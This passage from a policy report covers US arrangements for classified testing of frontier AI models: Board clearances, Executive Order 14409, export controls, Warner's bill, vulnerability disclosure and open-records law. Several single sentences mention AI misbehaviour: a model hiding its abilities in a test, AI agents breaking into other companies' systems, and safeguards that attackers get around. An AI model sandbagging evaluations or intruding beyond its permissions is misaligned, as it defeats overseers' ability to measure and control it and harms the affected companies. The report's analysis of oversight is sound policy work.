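The first meeting has to produce only bylaws and a schedule, so uncleared members could do that work. A classified vote soon afterwards would be more worrying, because few outside members might be cleared by then. The Board would decide by a majority of those present and voting, so if five officials and two outsiders were in the room, the officials could outvote the outsiders on what counts as a dangerous capability. The Board could prevent a vote with so few outsiders by requiring in its bylaws that, say, four be present for any classified vote.

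### Clearing a company

Company engineers cannot see classified material until their employer has a facility clearance, a finding that the company itself is eligible. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* bars a company from applying for its own clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company and show that it needs access to meet a legitimate government requirement. The company must also operate in the United States under American law.

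The company's senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all hold clearances. According to the eCFR, anyone else with power over the company's affairs, such as a majority shareholder, must either get a clearance or formally give up access to classified information. A founder could keep control of an AI company without reading its classified work, but someone with a clearance would have to be its senior manager.

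Voluntary model testing fits these rules awkwardly. The rules allow an agency to sponsor a company for an "agreement" as well as for a contract, which could cover a testing arrangement under the June order. But the rules on individual staff refer to work on a classified contract. An agency could instead request a limited facility clearance, which covers a single narrow arrangement and only that agency's classified information. That would suit a developer that needs to hear about one test and has no other defence business.

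The foreign-ownership review examines whether a foreign investor or government could use its influence to get access to classified information or disrupt classified work. It matters to AI companies because they raise so much money abroad; Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken investment from Gulf state funds. If a foreign shareholder has a small stake and no right to a board seat, the company's directors may only need to pass a resolution confirming that the shareholder will have no access to classified information. If the investor has a right to a seat but not control, the company may have to appoint a cleared American as an outside director. A foreign owner with effective control can keep some influence over the business but not a majority of the board, and the Director of National Intelligence's office would have a say in whether the company could see SCI.

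A company must report significant changes in foreign ownership within 30 days. At a meeting in March, a speaker asked DCSA to allow more time, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026). The speaker also asked it to stop forcing universities to use a process built for businesses. This second request matters if officials want academics to run classified tests on campus.

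A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval to store classified information on its premises. For SCI, it also needs an accredited room, called a SCIF. A small developer could send its staff to a government SCIF instead, but they would have to leave their notes there.

Jones notes in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that DCSA tells companies it cannot predict how long a facility clearance will take. By Jones's figures, DCSA handles 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and sends back 67% of them as incomplete. It aims to complete facility and foreign-ownership vetting within 14 days of receiving a package in 90% of cases. Even if it meets that target, a developer that waits until its model is finished to look for a sponsor will probably release the model before its engineers can hear the classified results.

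### Everyone or a subgroup

Warner's bill would clear the whole Board. The advantage is that all members would vote on the same evidence, and no member could end an argument by citing secrets that others had not seen.

The rule also narrows the choice of members. People with SCI access must submit writing on related subjects for government review before publishing it, even after they leave. An academic who publishes on model security every few months may not accept such review for a part-time seat. The Board would also lose anyone who failed the vetting, even though much of its work, such as standard formats for model cards, doesn't require classified information.

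The alternative is to clear a few members and have them report to the rest. The bill lets the Board create subgroups with the chair's approval but would still require every member to get a clearance. Four cleared members could study classified test results and recommend a threshold in an unclassified paper. The others would have to accept some of the evidence on trust or reject advice they could not check.

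A better rule would be to sponsor every member for a clearance but let those who fail or refuse the vetting keep their seats for unclassified work. The Board would then have two classes of member, which Warner's bill avoids. But officials could no longer remove someone from the Board's unclassified work by denying them a clearance.

### Experts from AI companies

People who train frontier models know things that few outsiders do, such as which safeguards are easy to remove and how a model might hide its abilities in a test. But their employers would like to know how the government tests models and what it has found in competitors' models. A Board of unaffiliated experts would avoid that conflict of interest but would have less recent experience of building the largest models.

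The U.S. Senate bill accepts company experts and relies on a conflict-of-interest policy that the Board must write and enforce. Members would owe the Board a fiduciary duty to put its interests first. They would have to publicly disclose their relevant jobs and financial ties, and report even the appearance of a conflict. They could not take part in deliberations or votes from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit". A member who broke the policy would lose the seat, as the bill provides no lighter penalty.

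The test of direct and material benefit leaves a large gap. Suppose an engineer from one developer votes to raise the threshold at which a model counts as frontier, and the change exempts her employer's next model from mandatory testing. She could argue that the threshold applies to every company and that her employer gets no special benefit. The Board could close this gap by listing threshold votes as conflicts in its policy.

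Recusal also does nothing about what a member has already read. The bill requires the policy to keep a conflicted member out of deliberations and votes, but does not expressly require anyone to withhold the papers from her. Her nondisclosure agreement would bar her from telling colleagues about a weakness in the government's tests, but she would still remember it when she helped design her employer's next model. Agencies have the power to withhold particular items, and could use it to keep rivals' results and live test questions from company members.

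Another option is to use company experts as advisers without a vote. They could explain how a model works, answer the Board's questions and leave before the Board discusses other developers. The Board would lose little of their expertise, and this seems the safer choice for decisions on thresholds.

### Researchers who are not US citizens

The clearance rule in Warner's bill would in practice limit the Board to US citizens, although the bill does not mention citizenship. A non-citizen cannot get a Top Secret clearance, and a member who cannot get one would have to leave. Naturalised citizens are eligible, but investigators will look into their foreign ties.

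The contractor rules in the eCFR contain one exception for non-citizens, called a limited access authorisation. An agency can grant it when a specific contract urgently needs someone's rare skills and no suitable American is readily available. It never covers Top Secret material, intelligence or nuclear weapons data, and the government must have approved the information for release to the person's country. A Canadian might get one to work on a set of hacking tasks classified Secret, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly would not. Neither could attend a briefing on intercepted messages, because those are intelligence.

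This seriously handicaps American AI companies because many of their researchers come from abroad. If the engineer who best understands a model's safeguards is an Indian citizen, the company has to send an American colleague to the classified briefing. The colleague may learn that the safeguards fail against a certain attack but be unable to tell the engineer who could fix them.

Broad nationality rules can also affect everyone else, as June's export directive on Anthropic's models did. Two weeks later, officials let Mythos 5 return, but only for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

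Agencies can avoid much of the problem by keeping work unclassified where possible. Non-citizens can write test questions from published flaws, check the statistics and review a company's own results. When findings have to stay secret, testers could send the company an unclassified repair instruction, as in the Tidegate example.

### Revoking a clearance

A government that grants clearances can also take them away, and the courts have given it wide discretion to do so. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Thomas Egan worked at a submarine base in Washington state. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, and dismissed him because his job required one. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal.

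The justices ruled by five votes to three that the appeals board could not review the reasons for denying the clearance. The board could still check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting whether a person might betray secrets is a judgement for the executive branch. An AI Risk Board member who lost a clearance after criticising the NSA would face the same obstacle.

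President Trump has used this power against people who had angered him. On 9 April 2025 he ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who led CISA during the 2020 election and rejected Trump's claims that the election was stolen. The same memorandum suspended the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked, while agencies reviewed them. An AI company would have to consider that risk before letting an outspoken employee join the Board. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, including Vinh Nguyen, a senior NSA data scientist who worked on AI.

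*Egan* leaves some room for a challenge. The case concerned an appeal under employment law, and judges have disagreed about how far it blocks claims that a revocation violated the Constitution. In December 2025 a federal district judge, Amir Ali, blocked the revocation of the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Ali found Zaid likely to prove that the government had punished him for his legal work and denied him a fair process. The order was preliminary and left agencies free to review Zaid's clearance in the ordinary way. A Board member with similar evidence might win, but could miss months of classified meetings while waiting for a ruling.

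Congress can do more than the courts. The *Egan* majority wrote that judges are reluctant to intervene in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and Warner's bill contains no such provision. It requires a member's removal when officials deny the first clearance but does not mention a later revocation, so a member who lost a clearance in the second year might keep the seat but be shut out of every classified session. Congress could add a right to written reasons and a quick appeal to officials outside the agencies whose work the Board examines. A President might object that the Constitution gives the executive control of clearances, and the courts have not settled how far Congress can go.

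Officials can shut out a troublesome member without revoking the member's clearance, by deciding that the member has no need to know and refusing one file at a time. A revocation leaves a record and may attract press attention, but the bill does not require anyone to record these refusals. The Board's bylaws could direct its staff to log every request for a classified document, the agency's answer and the date, so members could see whether one of them was getting fewer files than the rest.

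## Testing models with intelligence and defence agencies

An agency needs a model to test before cleared reviewers can read any results. Under Executive Order 14409, developers provide models through a voluntary framework that the White House has not published. Some of its terms appear in the order, and others are known only through people briefed on White House meetings with AI companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports what officials told the companies, and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) adds details from another source.

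The table follows Heron, the invented American model from the sorting example, through the process.

| Step | Documented in the order | Reported | Secret or unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer approaches the government | It can ask whether a model under development is covered | Officials want a version close to release | Which office receives the request |
| Officials decide whether Heron is covered | The NSA's director makes the determination | Covered models are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a national security risk | The threshold |
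| Agencies get access | Up to 30 days before Heron goes to trusted partners | Secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whether agencies receive the weights |
| Agencies test Heron | A classified process measures its cyber capabilities | Officials from several offices take part | The tasks, the facilities and the scores |
| Findings go back to the developer | Agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | No details | What developers have learned so far |
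| Trusted partners get early access | The developer and the government choose them together | In June, two companies released models to small groups known to the government | The criteria and the current list |

### The 30-day window

Agencies can have access for up to thirty days before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not to the public. Suppose a developer plans to release Heron to some banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April. Agencies could have access from 30 January at the earliest until 1 March. The order does not provide for another test in March, when the developer might still be changing the model.

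Officials prefer to test a nearly finished model, which makes the test more realistic but leaves the developer less time to fix what testers find. By then, the company's own staff may also have used earlier versions for months. Nolan calls this internal use a blind spot in many proposals for governing AI, and notes that an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the framework has no process for companies to tell the public about harm that models cause before release.

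The order does not define "access". Agencies might get a copy of the weights, or only a connection to a model running on the company's computers. The reported rules on secure storage suggest that someone has to keep a copy in a protected place. Axios also wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but did not specify whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's staff. If so, a company could lose much of the use of its best model for a month, which would give it a strong reason to submit the model late or not at all.

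Developers must also consider what they reveal. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that take part to face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of their own attack tests. Ropes & Gray (2026) advised companies to study the intellectual-property terms before joining. It also warned that a foreign developer might face trouble in its own country for giving its model to an American signals intelligence agency.

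A developer that volunteers its model for testing has no right to see the results. The words "as appropriate" let officials tell Heron's developer that the model is covered without saying which safeguards failed. Developers have less reason to volunteer if they expect to learn nothing, so agencies that want them to keep volunteering should at least describe each weakness the developer could fix.

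### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

CAISI was testing models under its own agreements before the June order. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. These build on earlier voluntary agreements and allow testing in classified environments.

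Under these agreements, CAISI studies versions of the models with some or all of their safeguards removed. A commercial model may refuse to write an attack that it is able to write, so testing the public version can understate its abilities. Attackers often find ways around safeguards, so the agencies need to know what the model can do without them.

The centre has little knowledge of its own about nuclear weapons or foreign hacking operations. In November 2024 the Commerce Department created a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to bring in agencies that have that knowledge. The AI Safety Institute chaired it. The taskforce's first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop test methods and run tests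 together. For example, a weapons laboratory could write and mark questions about nuclear material, while the Institute obtained the model and dealt with the company.

The TRAINS taskforce does not appear in the June order or in NIST's current description of the centre. But the centre's duties in that description include coordinating with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies to develop test methods and carry out tests. Joint work may therefore continue even if the taskforce no longer meets.

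NIST's rule that the centre leads only unclassified evaluations is compatible with the May agreements, because testers can produce an unclassified result inside a classified facility. The centre can also help with a secret test that another agency leads. But if the NSA leads the secret part, it also controls the most sensitive findings, so the centre's scientists might help to test Heron and then be unable to read the NSA's conclusions.

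The classified process in the June order covers only hacking, so anyone who wants secret tests of biological or nuclear risks would have to add them. The order gives no task to the Energy Department, whose computers, Horizon says, were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. Horizon suggests the department's three nuclear weapons laboratories as possible sites for secret tests, since they have the facilities and experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also named the department as a possible place for such work.

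### The June directive to Anthropic

On 12 June the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through an export directive, without using the framework. The directive was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could export or transfer the models or give access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined its legal basis.

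Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the decision and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could therefore restrict two of the most capable models in the world without the consultation that the June order requires of the NSA's director.

The government lifted the controls in two stages. In late June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the risks and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June he withdrew the controls completely. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would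 reach people who should not have them. Lutnick also said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could not tell from these phrases what it would have to change to avoid similar controls.

OpenAI was more cautious. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it gave to the government. It got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the threat of export controls had made the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. The think tank, which is critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI could have refused the request, but few companies would have done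 so just after seeing a competitor lose its two best products for two weeks.

### Warner's 21-day rule

Senator Warner's bill in the U.S. Senate would legally require a provider to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before the provider "introduces" it "into interstate or foreign commerce". Access would include the model's weights and the software needed to run it. The bill covers serious risks to the economy and public health as well as national security, so it could apply to a model with dangerous biological skills. It has no exemption for open models, which anyone can download.

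Testers who have a model's weights can run it on government computers, remove its safeguards and repeat an attack thousands of times without the company watching. But anyone who broke into those computers could steal the entire model. The Congressional Research Service has warned that attackers may target the model details and threat data that the June order would concentrate in federal systems.

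The bill does not define when a provider introduces a model into commerce. If selling Heron to banks on 1 March counts, the developer must give it to the NSA by 8 February. If only the public release on 1 April counts, the deadline is 11 March, and the banks would have Heron ten days before the NSA. Using a model inside the company probably would not count, so the blind spot that Nolan describes would remain.

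Under the bill, a provider that broke the rule would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, with no maximum. The minimum comes to about $3 million a month, which is not much for a company with billions in revenue. Before the fine applied, the Attorney General would have to give the provider seven days to withdraw the model and provide it to the NSA. Losing a popular product would probably cost the provider more than the fine.

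The seven days create a loophole. A developer could release a model without telling the NSA, wait for the Attorney General's notice, and then comply without paying anything. With an open model, nobody could undo the release, because people would already have copies.

The fine runs for each day the model is on sale without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance", so a provider that missed the deadline might have to keep paying while the NSA finished writing it. A better rule would stop the fine when the provider hands over the model.

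The bill would not let the NSA block a release. If testers found that Heron could shut down a power grid, its developer could still release it after the 21 days, unless the government used export controls or another law. The bill's main advantage over the June order is that a company could not decline the test. The order's voluntary scheme can allow nine more days of testing, but there is no testing if the company declines.

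### Sending secrets back to industry

Agencies sometimes learn things that a developer urgently needs to know but its engineers are not cleared to read. Warner's bill proposes a pilot programme for intelligence about foreign threats, such as theft of a model's weights, sabotage of its training data, or attempts to copy its abilities by asking it large numbers of questions. The NSA's director would have 180 days to set up the programme and run it for at least three years. Only American companies that provide AI services or infrastructure to a federal agency could join.

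The bill suggests several ways to make secret intelligence usable. Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign spy claims to have altered Quillset, a fictional free program that Heron's developer uses to sort training data.

- A tear line would divide the NSA's report in two. The upper part would describe the intercepted message. The lower part would say only that version 3 of Quillset is unsafe and explain how to recognise the altered file, so that engineers without clearances could read it.
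- A declassified summary would be a separate document. It might warn every developer that foreign spies are targeting data-sorting programs, without mentioning the message or the spy.
- A classified annex would give further details, such as which kinds of training data the altered program corrupts and why the NSA believes the message.
- Cleared staff at the company would read the annex in a secure room and direct the repair. They could tell their colleagues only what the NSA had authorised.

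An engineer who sees only the lower part of the report has to take the warning on trust. Replacing Quillset might mean stopping a training run that has already cost millions of dollars. A cleared colleague who has read the evidence can help decide whether that is worth it. The written warning therefore works best at companies that also have cleared staff, and small developers may have none.

Even a short warning can expose a source. If only four people knew which version of Quillset the spy had altered, naming that version could lead the spy's employers to guess that one of the four had talked or that someone was reading their messages. The NSA might have to delay the warning or make it vaguer, and the developer would go on using the program in the meantime.

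The bill would also let companies use the intelligence only to counter malicious foreign activity against the supply chains of AI models that the federal government buys. Most developers sell much the same model to the government and to other customers. Heron's developer would therefore need the NSA to confirm that it could also repair the commercial version. Congress could avoid this problem by extending the permission to all of a participant's models.

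This pilot is for intelligence, not test results. For test results, the bill relies on the NSA's security guidance, and the June order relies on the sharing of assessments. Agencies could still use the pilot's methods for test results.

### GOLD EAGLE and the NSA's two jobs

A model under test may also find flaws in other companies' software, as Heron did in Tidegate, the invented program that controls water pumps. The June order required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse by 2 July to check such flaws and coordinate their repair. The White House launched it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE, but it cannot order a company to fix anything. It brings together the White House, the Treasury, CISA, the Defense Department, operators of critical infrastructure and groups that maintain free software, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability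 coordination* (2026).

*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes a reporting tool, released by CISA and the Treasury in August, that helps to identify duplicate reports and check new ones. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to repair first. That would be useful, since AI models can now find flaws faster than many organisations can fix them.

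Companies may hesitate to report flaws in their own systems. A lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that such a report could give regulators, or people suing a bank, evidence that the bank knew about the problem. Ropes & Gray notes that a 2015 law on sharing cyber information may protect companies, but only if the law covers what they share.

A more serious worry is that the NSA could exploit flaws that are reported so that they can be repaired. The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA, among other agencies, on the clearinghouse. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, sometimes through flaws unknown to the software's maker. At the launch, officials did not say which agency would run GOLD EAGLE from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

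Keeping a software flaw secret has caused harm before. For years the NSA used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone might have stolen the tool. Hackers published EternalBlue in April 2017, a month after Microsoft issued a patch. In May, North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which spread through computers whose owners had not installed the patch and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

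The government handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a set of rules for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or keep it for spying. The current charter dates from November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it with a recommendation, and other agencies have five working days to object. If they cannot agree, the decision goes to a board that includes the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments as well as the intelligence agencies. The board weighs how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in secrecy, and the board must review every withheld flaw each year.

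In the Tidegate case, the NSA might want to keep the flaw secret because water companies in a hostile country use the same program. The Department of Homeland Security would reply that American towns also depend on the program. The charter gives the second argument more weight, so the board ought to tell Tidegate's maker about the flaw.

The process has several weaknesses. It is executive policy, so a President can change it, and the NSA runs its secretariat. The charter also allows agreements with private companies to limit what the government can disclose. An agency that found a flaw in Tidegate while testing Heron under a nondisclosure agreement might therefore need the consent of Heron's developer to tell Tidegate's maker. Agencies could prevent this by reserving the right in every testing agreement to report flaws in other companies' products.

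Outsiders also have little evidence of how well the process works. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept secret.

AI strengthens the case for disclosure. If a foreign model can find the Tidegate flaw within a week, the NSA gains little by keeping it secret, while every town that uses the program stays exposed. Warner's bill would require a report to Congress within 90 days on whether faster discovery changes the balance between secrecy and disclosure. It would also require agencies to examine whether the process can handle flaws in AI models themselves, including how many warnings agencies would have to send. In the meantime, officials could promise that GOLD EAGLE will send every confirmed flaw straight to the software's maker and that the NSA will not exploit it first. Companies would then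 have much less reason to fear that reporting a flaw would help the NSA attack their customers.

### Who directs the civilian tester

One response to the NSA's conflict of interest is to put a civilian agency in charge of testing, as the FRONTIER Act would do. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and a co-sponsor of the bill, told Nolan that AI governance belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". When the May agreements came out, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, called CAISI the right home for evaluation. The counterargument is that a civilian office would still depend on the NSA for much of what it knows about foreign hackers. Joint testing, as in TRAINS, seems a sensible answer, but it needs a civilian partner strong enough to disagree with the NSA.

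CAISI is not in a strong position. In November, two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The two spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Their account fits the earlier plan to move senior staff to the White House, but it does not show that anyone has changed a test result.

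The same story gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year. In April the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the AI industry. The informal arrangement adds to the danger, because without a written order it is hard to find out who asked for a change. Supporters reply that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, since larger agencies can easily ignore an office with such a small budget and no permanent head. But the centre could have that influence without giving the White House control over its results. Its scientists could sign and date their findings before sending them outside the centre, and log each later change with the name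 of the person who asked for it.

### Early access and favoured firms

Trusted partners get a powerful model before their competitors do. A bank or a power company can use that time to find and repair its weaknesses before attackers can use the model. Early access can also bring commercial advantages, since a security company that had Heron early could have a new product ready on the day of the public release, when its rivals were only starting work. Ropes & Gray warned that the framework could create tiers of companies, some with preferential access to the best models.

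Axios reported that officials have not said how they choose the partners or whether foreign governments can qualify. The Center for American Progress offers a deliberately extreme example, in which an administration secretly gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. No evidence suggests that this has happened, but "trusted partner" could mean almost anyone, because the order says only that early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure.

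Developers also differ in how much they know about the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies, but Nolan's source said only a handful were at the briefing. Axios found that even those companies have had to rely largely on memory.

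Developers of open models have mixed feelings about being left out. Avoiding the review may help them catch up with the largest companies, but customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the day after the August meetings that the administration was considering whether to add open models.

The best defence of early access is that the alternatives are worse. If a model that can break into networks is released to everyone at once, attackers can start using it before defenders have repaired anything. Without early access, the developer also decides alone when the public is ready. Water utilities and hospitals have a better claim than most to go first. This justifies giving defenders early access, but not keeping the rules for choosing them secret.

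The voluntary framework could borrow two ideas from Warner's bill. First, the NSA could not choose or exclude companies for the intelligence pilot in a way that gave one a competitive advantage over another, or exclude a company for its political views. Second, the bill would create a secure test-bed at the NSA, where operators of critical infrastructure and their software suppliers could try unreleased models against their own systems. Independent experts could also use it for security research, with limits on publishing classified or proprietary information. A small water company could use the test-bed to find out whether Heron can break into its pumps, even if the company wasn't on anyone's list of trusted partners.

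## Closing meetings and withholding records from the public

People who are neither officials nor trusted partners have two main legal routes to information about federal decisions on AI. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) opens to the public the meetings and papers of outside boards that advise agencies. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA) lets anyone request records that an agency already holds. Both laws allow some secrecy, but they presume openness and require officials to justify each exception.

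Executive Order 14409 creates no outside board, so FOIA is more useful than FACA for finding out about the secret tests. If Congress passed Senator Warner's bill, FACA would govern the AI Risk Board, except for FACA's main section on meetings, which the bill sets aside.

### How an advisory board closes a meeting

Under 5 U.S.C. 1009, an agency must announce a board's meeting in the Federal Register, and federal rules normally require 15 days' notice. Anyone may attend and submit a written statement. The board must keep detailed minutes of who was there, what they discussed and what they concluded. The public may also inspect its working papers and drafts unless a FOIA exemption covers them.

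The head of the agency can close a meeting, or part of one, on any of ten grounds that FACA borrows from another open-meetings law, the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976. These grounds include classified information, confidential commercial information and personal privacy. The agency head must explain the decision in writing. The board still has to keep minutes and, at least once a year, publish a summary of its activities that is as informative to the public as the exemptions allow.

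FACA does not apply to the CIA's advisory committees, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt the office's own committees for national security reasons. NIST, where Warner would put the AI Risk Board, has no such exemption.

### The five grounds in Warner's bill

The U.S. Senate bill would let the Board hold closed sessions "notwithstanding section 1009" whenever the Commerce Secretary determines that the matters to be discussed "involve" any of five kinds of information.

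| Ground in the bill | Can it close a meeting now? | What the bill would change |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Yes, if officials classified it properly | Little |
| Sensitive cybersecurity vulnerabilities | Only if another ground applies, such as classification | Boards could discuss an unrepaired flaw in private without classifying it |
| Threat information | Only if another ground applies | The bill does not define the term, which could cover a published report about hackers |
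| Proprietary business information | Yes, if a company supplied it and it is confidential | The bill drops both conditions |
| Other information exempt under FOIA | In part | The Secretary could also cite internal deliberations |

The Secretary could close a session on model cards because an engineer planned to describe an unreleased product, even though only classified information is by definition a state secret. Present law would also allow the engineer some privacy, but the Secretary would have to explain the closure in writing, and the reason for excluding the public would end when the Board moved to the next subject.

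The ground for vulnerabilities is the easiest to defend. If government testers find a flaw in the software that controls water pumps, the Board may need to discuss it before the maker can repair it. The flaw might not fit any of the ten existing grounds unless an official classified it, which would make it harder to warn the maker.

The last ground could do the most damage to open meetings. FOIA lets agencies withhold some internal advice and drafts, but Congress left that exemption out of the Sunshine Act because open meetings are meant to let people hear officials deliberate. The AI Risk Board would spend most of its time on drafts of tests, thresholds and best practices, and a Secretary could argue that almost any discussion of them would reveal exempt material.

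The bill also leaves unclear how much of section 1009 it would set aside. One clause requires the Board to adopt procedures consistent with FACA, including public notice and minutes, which suggests that Warner wanted to keep both for closed sessions. But that clause applies "unless otherwise specified", and a Secretary could argue that the closed-session clause specifies otherwise. The requirements for written reasons and a yearly summary appear only in section 1009, so they are more likely to be set aside.

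Suppose the Board plans to spend the morning of 15 October on a standard format for model cards and the afternoon on a classified hacking test. Under present law, the agency would publish a notice by 30 September, the Secretary would issue a written decision closing the afternoon session, and the public could attend the morning session. Under the bill, the Secretary could close the whole day because someone might mention a company's plans. Congress could avoid this by keeping section 1009 and adding one ground for closing discussions of unrepaired flaws.

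The bill also leaves unclear whether the public could see its registry of AI models. It would create a registry of "frontier models that are available to the public", and "available to the public" could describe either the models or the registry. If it describes only the models, NIST could keep the registry private.

### An AI commission with secrets and public duties

The government has already lost an argument that these laws did not apply to a body working on AI and national security. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI in defence and intelligence, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. The Commission received classified briefings and at first held closed meetings. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group, asked for its records and sued in September 2019.

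In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the Commission had to answer FOIA requests, because FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch" and Congress had used very similar words when it set up the Commission. In June 2020 he ruled that FACA applied as well. The government had argued that one body could not be both an agency, which must release records to the public, and an advisory committee, which must hold open meetings. McFadden found that Congress was free to impose both duties. The Commission then began to hold public meetings.

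The two rulings required the Commission to separate its secrets from the rest of its work and defend each refusal under an exemption, but did not force it to publish anything classified. McFadden based both rulings on the text of the statute that created the Commission, so the wording Congress chooses for a new board matters a great deal.

Warner's bill mentions FOIA only as a reason to close meetings and does not exempt the Board's records from FOIA requests. Someone excluded from a closed session could therefore ask NIST for the minutes. The Secretary can close a session because a discussion will "involve" a protected subject, but NIST would have to show that an exemption covers each passage it withheld from the minutes. The right to request minutes would be of little use if the Board kept none for closed sessions.

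### The exemptions that matter for AI

FOIA has nine exemptions. Four of them will come up most often in disputes about AI testing.

- Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. A stamp on the page is not enough if the official broke the order's rules.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or clearly allows an agency to withhold. The Department of Justice keeps a list of statutes that courts have accepted, and notes that courts have sometimes disagreed about the same one.
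- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that someone outside the government supplied. An unreleased model's design would qualify. An agency's own opinion of the model generally would not, unless it revealed the design.
- Exemption 5 covers internal documents that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit, such as legal advice, communications with the President's close advisers, and discussions before a decision. It does not generally protect a policy that an agency has adopted and is applying.

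When part of a record is exempt, the agency must release any other part that it can reasonably separate. If a 20-page test report has three secret paragraphs, the agency should remove those paragraphs and release the rest. Since 2016 agencies have also had to foresee some harm from disclosure before they use most exemptions, so they can no longer withhold a document just because it is an internal draft.

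A requester can't easily dispute the contents of a document that only the government has read. In 1973 a federal appeals court addressed this problem in *Vaughn v. Rosen* by requiring an agency to itemise what it withholds and why. The list is now called a Vaughn index. A CIA example in ACLU's *Combined Exhibits* (2021) gives each document's date, length and subject, and the exemptions the agency claims. One entry is a draft outline about the fees that the CIA charges for FOIA requests. With that description, a requester can at least argue that the subject doesn't seem to need protection.

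A judge who doubts the index can read the documents in private (in camera inspection). In a case published by Justia, someone sought records of interviews conducted by the inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, and the judge ordered the agency to hand over everything it had withheld under exemption 5. Federal judges don't need a security clearance to read classified records, but they usually give great weight to officials' predictions about national security and seldom reject a claim under exemption 1.

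### Protect Democracy's request

The voluntary framework for submitting AI models is now a test of these rules. On 3 August 2026 an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was finished but wouldn't describe it. The official reportedly said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". According to Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote on X that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

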